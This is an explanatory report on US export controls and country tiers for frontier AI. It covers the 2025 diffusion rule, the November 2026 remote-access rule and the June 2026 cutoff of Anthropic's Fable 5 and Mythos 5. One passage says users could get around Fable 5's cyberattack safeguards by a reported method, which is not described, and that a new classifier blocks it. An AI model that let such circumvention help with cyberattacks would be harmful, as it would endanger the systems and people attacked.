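# Country tiers for access to frontier AI, and what allied export-control coalitions show about whether they last

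## Export controls, country tiers and frontier AI: the background

An export control is a government restriction on sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Most peacetime controls cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. They usually require an export licence, which is the government's permission to send a controlled item, or give access to it, abroad or to a foreign person. Governments seldom treat all foreign buyers alike. A country tier is a group of countries that receive the same terms of access to a controlled technology.

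Since 2022 the United States has extended this practice to artificial intelligence, especially frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) trace the steps in *Sovereign by necessity?*. In October 2022 the United States imposed controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A January 2025 rule sorted countries into three tiers, but the next administration rescinded it that May. In June 2026 an order stopped foreigners from using two models already in use from the American developer Anthropic, at first with no exception for allies.

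Western governments have jointly restricted technology exports before, most systematically through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which controlled exports to the communist bloc until 1994. How relevant its history is to AI depends on what a government is controlling and which countries it is targeting.

### One licence application

Geologists use gravity meters to look for ore, but the same measurements can help guide a missile. An American manufacturer might receive an order for one from a foreign university. *Steps for Using the EAR*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide to the US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, lists the facts that determine the manufacturer's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

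The maker starts by classifying the meter. The Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of controlled items, covers it under entry 6A007 for reasons of national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. An item without an entry goes into a residual class, EAR99, and needs no licence unless there is a problem with the buyer or the use, or an embargo applies. The maker may classify the meter without asking anyone, but is responsible for any mistake.

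The maker next checks the destination on the Country Chart, which has a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control. If there is an X where the row for the university's country meets one of the meter's columns, the maker needs a licence unless a standing licence exception covers the sale. If there is no X, the maker still has to check the buyer and the purpose. It cannot sell to a customer under a denial order, and it may need a licence if the meter is for work on a missile programme. If the maker needs a licence, it applies to the Bureau, which grants the licence, with or without conditions, or refuses it.

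The chart already ranks countries in a way, since two friendly countries can have different rows. Tiers make the ranking coarser and much easier to see. The regulations also do not cover published software and technology, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software, and this rule matters a good deal for AI.

### Why one supplier is not enough

Suppose that firms in two other countries make equally good gravity meters. If Washington refuses the licence, the university buys from one of them and the American firm loses the sale. Foreign availability means that a supplier outside the controls offers a comparable product, as these firms do.

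By 1969 Congress required the President to consider whether buyers could get an item elsewhere before controlling it, according to Casey (2023) in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, written for the Congressional Research Service. The current policy statement, in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, describes multilateral controls as "most effective" and unilateral controls on widely available items as "less effective". It deliberately stops short of calling those unilateral controls ineffective. Casey points out that a control by one supplier can still raise the price the target pays, because it leaves fewer sellers.

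Suppliers can agree to refuse the same buyers, but such an agreement is hard to keep. If every supplier refuses, the buyer goes without and they all share the gain in security. If one sells anyway, it gets the whole sale, perhaps at a higher price because its competitors have withdrawn, while the others lose business and bear the added risk. Supplying a buyer that another member has refused is called undercutting. To prevent it, a coalition needs at least a common list of items and some shared idea of when to refuse a sale. The existing supplier groups try to provide both, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Casey notes that none of these arrangements, past or present, has rested on legally binding commitments.

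Even a sole supplier needs other governments' help to control where its goods end up. Goods sold lawfully to one country can be re-exported to another, and only the first country's government is well placed to stop this. If that government will not act, the supplier can try to impose an extraterritorial control, a rule by which one state governs what foreign firms do abroad. The US regulations cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, and some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

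### Denying a target and ranking friends

CoCom's members were most NATO countries, Japan and Australia, and they aimed their controls at states outside the group. Casey classifies this as "restricted" coordination, in which a closed group of like-minded suppliers targets particular countries. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and is open to any state that meets its criteria and gets the members' consent. Its members agree on control lists, but each decides on its own exports.

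A tier list for AI divides even friendly countries into different levels of access. The 2025 rule gave eighteen close allies preferential access, imposed near-total restrictions on arms-embargoed countries, and capped the computing power that all other countries, including a number of American allies, could import.

CoCom needed its members' agreement because they made the restricted goods and could sell them, but a government that alone controls a technology can rank its allies without their consent. A dissatisfied CoCom member could sell to Moscow. A dissatisfied ally in a middle tier has no frontier model to sell, so it can only complain, buy from a rival supplier, or build its own. CoCom members gave up sales for a shared security benefit, whereas an ally in a lower tier gives up the technology itself and may doubt that it gets any security in return.

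The contrast is real but not absolute. Part of the case for restricting a friendly country is that goods may leak through it to an adversary, so a government trying to deny goods to an adversary can end up ranking its friends as well. CoCom members also remained subject to American controls. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes a US law that required the President to certify partner countries whose own controls met certain standards. American exports to certified countries would then be free of control, with limited exceptions. By the time of the study, the executive branch had not certified any country.

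CoCom is therefore good evidence of how suppliers agree on a control list, keep it current and enforce it. Parts of the AI supply chain still fit that pattern closely. In early 2023, for example, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to restrict chipmaking equipment for China after the United States had done so. CoCom is weaker evidence of how an ally behaves when it is itself denied access. Better precedents for that are cases such as satellite navigation, where the United States could deny its allies a service and Europe went on to build its own.

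### Chips, weights and hosted access

Governments can tier three things in AI, and they differ most in what the user still has if relations sour after delivery.

Chips are the most similar to the gravity meter, because the buyer owns them and refusing later sales does not disable them. The owner can use them to train or run whatever models it has. The supplier can still withhold the next generation, so it regains leverage slowly, as the hardware ages. In the meantime, the owner can also pass the chips on.

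Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds them can run, copy and alter the model without the developer's help. No government can recall a copy, so weights are the hardest of the three to control after release. But they are of little use without chips. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer.

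Hosted access is use of a model over the internet while its developer keeps the weights and can end the service. A customer who is cut off keeps the answers already received but cannot get new ones. Hosted access is the most convenient thing for the government ranking countries to control, because it can change the terms on any day, and that power is also what most worries allies. Controlling access by country requires a way to tell users apart by nationality. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to do this in June 2026 and so withdrew its two models from everyone.

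Whether hosted access counts as an export is disputed. Rozenshtein regards weights as the cleanest fit for export control law because they are the technology itself, but a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and a reply as a release of the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security had classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The best counter-argument concerns distillation, which means sending a model a massive number of questions and training another model on the answers. If this works well enough, access does hand over part of the technology. The essay answers that determined engineers can also recover source code from a finished program, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States still exempts finished programs. The argument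 from existing rules seems sound, though it leaves open whether Congress should change them. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access.

China proposes not to restrict the hosted use that Washington cut off in June. Its draft controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies and apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but they exclude use through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would also exclude technology already public through open-source releases.

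### Who supplies the frontier

As of December 2026, frontier models come from two countries, the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski call them the "producer states" and say they together hold about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are ahead. AsiaOne attributes that lead partly to American chip controls, but adds that Chinese rivals are finding workarounds and narrowing the gap.

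For an ally that Washington refuses, foreign availability therefore means, in practice, a Chinese model, often one whose weights anyone can download. It is uncertain how long that will last. AsiaOne reported that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If they did, weights already published would remain in circulation but fall further behind with each new generation.

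### Whether a list holds, and what it provokes

For a tier list to hold, countries in the lower tiers must go without the technology rather than get it through a third country or another supplier, and the government that wrote the list must keep it in place long enough to matter. The 2025 list failed the second condition, because the new administration withdrew it before its main obligations took effect.

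The other is whether the list drives countries to make the technology themselves. Casey makes the general point that buyers may develop replacements when they come to regard a supplier as unreliable. That could apply to a country with a low rank, and perhaps even more to one that does not know its rank, because it has no published cap to plan around and must prepare for the worst case.

In the autumn of 2026, the rules for access to frontier AI were unclear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the US administration had not published its framework for access to advanced models, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered or whether it barred sharing them with foreign governments. Some companies had early access as "trusted partners", a term that in 2026 could refer to a country, company or other body exempted from a restriction. The Information's *Confusion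 Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that the programme confused even American businesses. After the June cutoff, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The British MP Al Carns complained that researchers in Britain had been studying the model when access was cut off.

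Such calls for "sovereign AI" tend to conflate two aims. One is a fallback, a weaker system under a country's own control that keeps essential work going if foreign access ends. A government might build one from open weights and a domestic data centre. The other is independent capability, the ability to develop near-frontier models without another state's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that many states could control where and how models run but could not train them at the leaders' pace. They estimate that costs at the frontier multiply by 2 to 3.5 each year, which compounds to between 8 and 43 times over three years.

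The difference also matters to the government that ranks the countries. An ally with a fallback still wants the better model and has reason to accept conditions for it, while an ally with independent capability no longer needs permission and can sell to lower-ranked countries.

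## How countries were sorted for AI chips and model weights

The Biden administration issued its country ranking for AI, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025, a week before leaving office. "Diffusion" meant the spread of the technology abroad. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, calls the rule's controls arguably the most complex the Bureau of Industry and Security had ever issued.

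Much of the complexity arises because the Bureau required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any destination in the world, then wrote exceptions. The maker of a gravity meter, by contrast, needs a licence only if the Country Chart has an X in the relevant box. A country's tier for AI chips depended on which exceptions its companies could use.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave the best terms to eighteen partners. Twelve were in Europe: Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies in these places could buy the most advanced chips without a licence once they had signed a certificate. The buyer promised not to pass the chips to any company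 based or headquartered outside the favoured group, and not to rent such a company computing power for training the most advanced models, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text.

Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes had the worst terms. Perkins Coie lists 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran but also Haiti, Lebanon and Zimbabwe. The Bureau kept its existing policy towards them, which was to presume that it would refuse a licence. All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), fell into a middle group with caps.

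The Bureau classified companies by ownership as well as location. A data centre in Berlin with a Polish parent company could not use the exception for partners. The Bureau also favoured the United States slightly over the eighteen partner countries. An American cloud company that wanted a general authorisation to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

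### What a data centre in Warsaw could buy

The Bureau counted chips in units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak number of operations per second, weighted by the length of the numbers it works on. Perkins Coie's conversions come to about 15,800 TPP for a high-end AI chip of the time. At that rate, a buyer in a middle-group country had these options:

| Route | Limit in TPP | High-end chips, roughly | Counts against the national cap |
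|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, after assurances from the buyer's government | Up to 1,580 million per country | 100,000 | Yes |
| Validated data-centre company | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, per company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |

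Suppose the rule had stayed in force and two companies each wanted 20,000 high-end chips in late 2026, one German-owned in Frankfurt and the other Polish-owned in Warsaw. Germany and Poland are both in the European Union, but the rule put Germany among the partners and Poland in the middle group.

The Frankfurt company would need no licence and face no cap. It would sign the certificate once. Its order would total about 316 million TPP, above the reporting threshold of 253 million, so the supplier would have to send the certificate to the Bureau before the first shipment.

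The Warsaw company could buy only 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and only directly from the exporter. With a licence it could buy all 20,000, but the Bureau's policy was to refuse licences once Poland's cap was full. The order would use two fifths of that cap, so only two such orders would fit before 2028. If the Polish government gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips, the cap could double and five would fit.

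The company could also apply to become a "validated end user", for which the Bureau would vet in advance its security, its ownership and any dealings with governments or armed forces in the embargoed group. If it passed, it would get its own allowance, which would have reached about 270,000 chips by late 2026. That is more than five times Poland's basic cap, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that the allowance would not have counted towards that cap.

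The cap was therefore much less strict than it looked. It mainly constrained companies that could not pass an American security review or did not want to undergo one, and the Bureau openly hoped that the cap would push them to apply. The validated allowance was a firmer limit, which the Bureau set about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the leading models to need. A Polish company was therefore meant to stay about a generation behind, however good its security, while a German company was free to try to train a frontier model at home.

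Poland stood to lose mostly ownership of computing power, and might still have ended up with plenty of it on its soil. A company from the United States or a partner country could get a general authorisation and place up to 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country. A company with a million high-end chips could install 70,000 of them in Warsaw, more than Poland's basic cap, and none would count towards that cap.

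### Closed weights and a moving threshold

The rule also created a control on closed model weights, meaning those the developer has not published, for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie put this at about double the training of the most advanced models of the day, so the control would have applied only to future models. The Bureau of Industry and Security used training operations as a stand-in for capability, and conceded that better measures might emerge. It chose this threshold because of foreign availability, since weaker models were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable ones.

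Companies headquartered in a partner country could hold controlled weights anywhere outside the embargoed group if the storage site met security standards. The Bureau would by default refuse applications from companies headquartered in other countries. It allowed small exports of chips but made no similar allowance for weights, because a single theft could be enough to do harm and a thief could more easily remove the developer's safeguards.

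The control also applied to weights that foreign companies produced abroad, if they trained the model on chips subject to the American rules. A French developer whose model passed the threshold would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Polish customer, and would probably not have got one.

The Bureau exempted published weights, judging that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because small research groups used them to study safety. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the threshold for closed models would rise from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. This made sense because nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free to download. But it also let a foreign company raise the American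 threshold by publishing a good enough model. In January 2025 the Bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the rule had lasted until Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, American officials would have had to work out how much computation it took to match a Chinese model, and might have had to exempt every closed model below that level. They had faced a similar problem with the country tiers for computers in the 1990s.

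The Bureau placed no new restriction on using a model through an app or a programming interface, the kind of access that the US government cut off in June 2026.

### What explains the list

The Bureau gave two criteria for the eighteen countries. The government had to have measures against diversion, which is when goods sold lawfully to one buyer end up with another whom the exporting government would have refused. The country also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways the Bureau described differently for chips and model weights. For chips, the uses had to advance the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. For model weights, the Bureau referred to significant economic benefits, so a country could plausibly meet one version of this criterion and fail the other.

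The actual list is hard to derive from these criteria. The explanatory text contains no scores and no assessment of any country that the Bureau left out. Alliance membership does not explain the list, because Poland and Portugal belong to NATO but were in the middle group, while Ireland is not a member but was a partner. Nor did the Bureau rely on the group of favoured destinations already in its regulations, known as A:5, which includes Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. According to Perkins Coie, the Bureau did rely partly on that group in a supplementary rule, published on 16 January 2025, to decide which chip designers to trust.

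Their role in the chip supply chain explains why some countries are on the list. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make equipment or components that the United States cannot easily replace, and it needs their help to restrict China. That does not explain why New Zealand is on the list. The most likely explanation is a mixture of importance to the supply chain, intelligence ties and confidence in particular governments, but this is a guess, and an excluded government would also have to guess. Such a government could double its cap by giving assurances, but the explanatory text describes no way to join the eighteen.

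### The objections and the defence

Ten of the European Union's 27 members were partners. In the Union's single market, a company in Frankfurt can normally sell a server to one in Warsaw as freely as to one in Munich. Under the certificate, the Frankfurt company would have promised an American agency not to make the Warsaw sale without permission. On the day the administration announced the rule, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that they were concerned about restrictions on some member states and their companies. They argued that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk.

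The lower rank was awkward for Poland, Portugal and Switzerland even if the cap never limited their purchases, because investors could consider the ranking when choosing a site for a large data centre. The Bureau in effect answered that companies could apply for validation. That is a reasonable answer for a single company, but it does not explain to a government why its companies must apply when their German competitors need not.

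Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the rule was "designed to safeguard the most advanced AI technology" from foreign adversaries (quoted in Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a fuller defence in the rule's explanatory text. It argued that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, so controlling exports to China alone was not enough. It also argued that any export carried some risk of theft or diversion, even to an ally with strong controls. Middle-group countries, it said, would still have enough chips to build any model short of the frontier, and a staged release would give governments time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before its weights and the largest clusters spread around the world.

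The argument about leaks is strong for the middle group as a whole, because many of its countries had weak export controls. It is much weaker for the group's EU members, about which the Bureau offered no evidence. The argument for delay is serious, but it supports a delay for everyone outside a few secure sites, so it does not explain why a company in Madrid could go ahead at once while one in Lisbon had to wait.

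The rule's supporters could fairly claim that it was predictable. The Bureau published the caps for the next three years, along with the allowances for validated companies, so a capped country such as Poland knew its limit in advance. The Bureau also set up a public dashboard showing how much of each cap was in use.

### Withdrawal before the rule applied

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, and had until January 2026 to meet some of the security standards. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Bureau promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it later. The formal rescission took another eighteen months.

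This is poor evidence about whether tiers last once they are in use. No country reached its cap, so nobody learned whether chips would have leaked from partners to the middle group, whether Poland would have turned to Chinese suppliers, or whether companies would have accepted the validation process. Four months was also far too short for an excluded ally to build anything of its own.

The decision to drop the rule is better evidence about how long a list lasts when one government writes it alone. The Bureau issued the rule without asking for public comment, as the law allowed, and no partner country had signed an agreement. The next administration could therefore drop it without a vote in Congress or a negotiation abroad. Industry and allied governments were both protesting at the time (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Their protests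 may have contributed to the decision, but a new president was likely to revisit a rule that his predecessor had issued in his last week in office, and there is no good way to separate the causes.

When the Bureau finally removed the rule in November 2026, it dropped the country ranking and the control on model weights but kept an exception that lets manufacturers move chips through their supply chains. It also kept the rule's worldwide extension of American jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster points out. Any future country ranking would need that jurisdiction to govern what foreign factories ship.

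### The list of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Its summary, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), names five countries that now need a licence for advanced AI chips, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries, and it sets no national caps. No EU member is among the five, so the split in the single market that troubled the Commission is gone, and the countries with cause to complain are now mostly in Southeast Asia.

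*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It is odd that BIS, the agency with the most experience of licensing, apparently did not write it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", as quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

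In ordinary diversion, a chip moves, as when a Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in a third country to buy it or a local dealer resells it. But chips can also stay lawfully in Malaysia while a company in China rents them over the internet to train a model. Controls on shipping do not stop this, so the new rule regulates chips according to what the data centre will do with them. An exporter needs a licence, wherever the data centre is, if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or the embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries. That is about 760 of the high-end chips in the Warsaw example, a tiny fraction of a modern training cluster.

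According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. The control also applies if the operator takes on such a customer years after buying the chips. American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods often depends on how much American content they contain, but here any amount is enough. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The firm thinks some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements can be contested. The systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are exempt.

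John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing a loophole that China had exploited for years. The case for the limits on remote computing is good. If the United States wants to deny China the chips, it makes little sense to let Chinese companies rent them in neighboring countries.

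The case for the list of five is harder to judge because the Bureau did not publish its evidence of diversion country by country, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. The article also mentions an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over possible breaches of the chip controls. The rule does not cite that case, however, and suspicion of one company in Singapore is not evidence about Brazil. All five countries may well have a leakage problem, but their governments have not seen the case against them, just as Poland's had not in 2025.

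Sales to American-owned companies in the five countries do not need the new licence if the exporter reports them. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor must therefore wait for the US government's permission, which an American-owned one nearby does not need. The security argument for this exemption is that American authorities can more easily inspect and punish an American parent company. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, much as the 7 per cent allowance would have done in Poland. The rule also hurts chip designers in the five countries by leaving them fewer ways to convince factories elsewhere that their designs fall outside the controls.

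The 2025 rule offered middle-group governments a larger cap in return for assurances, while the new one relies more on threats. The Bureau of Industry and Security will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", though it does not define toleration. Possible consequences include import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system. The Commerce Secretary can also add any country to the list at short notice, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

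## How access to running models was cut off and restored in 2026

The chip rules of January 2025 and November 2026 do not affect a customer in Paris who uses an American model over the internet. But for eighteen days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred such customers with a letter to a single company.

### The letter of 12 June

On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), national security agencies would use classified benchmarks to decide which models were covered. Developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and the government could choose "trusted partners" to share that early access.

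A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Glasswing already extended well beyond the United States. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care bodies, had received access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

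On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn him of a letter, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government was concerned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks, but Anthropic and a group of outside security experts disputed that the reported method for doing this gave users anything they could not get from other models.

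The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship, so it switched off both models for all customers. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have worked, because the order covered a French engineer in Chicago but not an American in Paris.

Its own staff were another difficulty. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that such a ban locks out most of their engineers. That probably overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers have become US citizens. But even if the share were much smaller, it would be hard to maintain a model that those people could not access.

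Lutnick may have wanted the shutdown. According to an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned back after reading the letter and realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is accurate, the ban on foreigners was a way to recall a product rather than a serious attempt to rank countries. Froman makes a similar point about the choice of tool in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, arguing that without a federal law on AI, the government could act only through "ad hoc legal contortions" such as export controls. The episode is therefore poor evidence about how a considered country list for hosted access would work, though it is much better evidence of how quickly Washington can end that access and how little warning an ally would get.

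### From Evian to the end of the controls

The leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies met three days later in the French resort of Evian. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several member countries asked Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. Diplomatic sources told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. A scheme for countries would have created a tier, with the same terms for everyone in Italy, for example, while a scheme for companies would have let Washington approve one Italian bank and refuse another.

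The allies argued that better models would help them build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. This was a sensible argument to put to this administration, but it did not produce an agreement. The talks were exploratory, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the leaders did not discuss the directive when they later met Trump and the heads of the AI companies.

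Commerce made its first exemption on 26 June. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the entities in an "Annex A", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those entities and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and Quartz (2026) reports that there were roughly 100. Employment by an approved organisation had therefore replaced citizenship as the test for access, so a Canadian who worked for a listed American company could use Mythos 5, but the Canadian government could not.

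Meanwhile, Anthropic engineers were in Washington working on the safeguards with government specialists. The official who spoke to Axios said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government, and the National Security Agency at first judged the changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the disputed method in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests that come up in routine programming.

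On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models, quickly report serious attempts to defeat its safeguards, and provide computing power for joint research.

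| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | The approved US organisations; other partners, at home and abroad, still waiting |

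The end of the controls did not restore foreign Glasswing partners' earlier access, and the government still influenced which foreigners got Mythos 5. From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to a German power company, but it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to its other partners, domestic and international. The European Commission was also still waiting for access. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that the Commission hoped to obtain Mythos through Glasswing and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

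### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

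The military-intelligence regulation fits the concern about cyberattacks reasonably well, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the Bureau some factual basis for finding a risk. The order's scope is harder to justify, because it used a regulation about a few hostile intelligence services to exclude every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The government could reply that a Chinese or Russian agent can open an account from any country, but such an agent can also pretend to be American, so this is a better argument for checking customers' identities than for a ban by nationality.

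On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act's emerging-technology section requires before the department identifies such a technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

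Both grounds also depend on the disputed idea that using a hosted model is an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau itself said that a customer who uses software over the internet, without receiving the source code or other technology, does not receive an export. The opinions were still on its website when the letter went out.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would give the Bureau explicit power in this area (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). The bill was still pending in the Senate Banking Committee in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. When the Senate sponsors introduced their version in December 2025, they stated that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Sen. McCormick's office's *Senators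 McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought the Bureau lacked the power. That inference is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency arguably already has. Still, the bill and the three opinions together make the government's legal position look weak. The chip rule of November 2026 avoids the problem by limiting remote computing through conditions on chip exports.

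On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act, among other laws, and asked the judge to set it aside. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on whether the letter was lawful, and the next company to receive one will have no precedent to rely on. One of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce can still pull access back when it sees fit, as Axios put it in July.

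### Who has chosen the users since July

The US government has also influenced access without issuing an order. On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of "trusted partners" at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards wider release.

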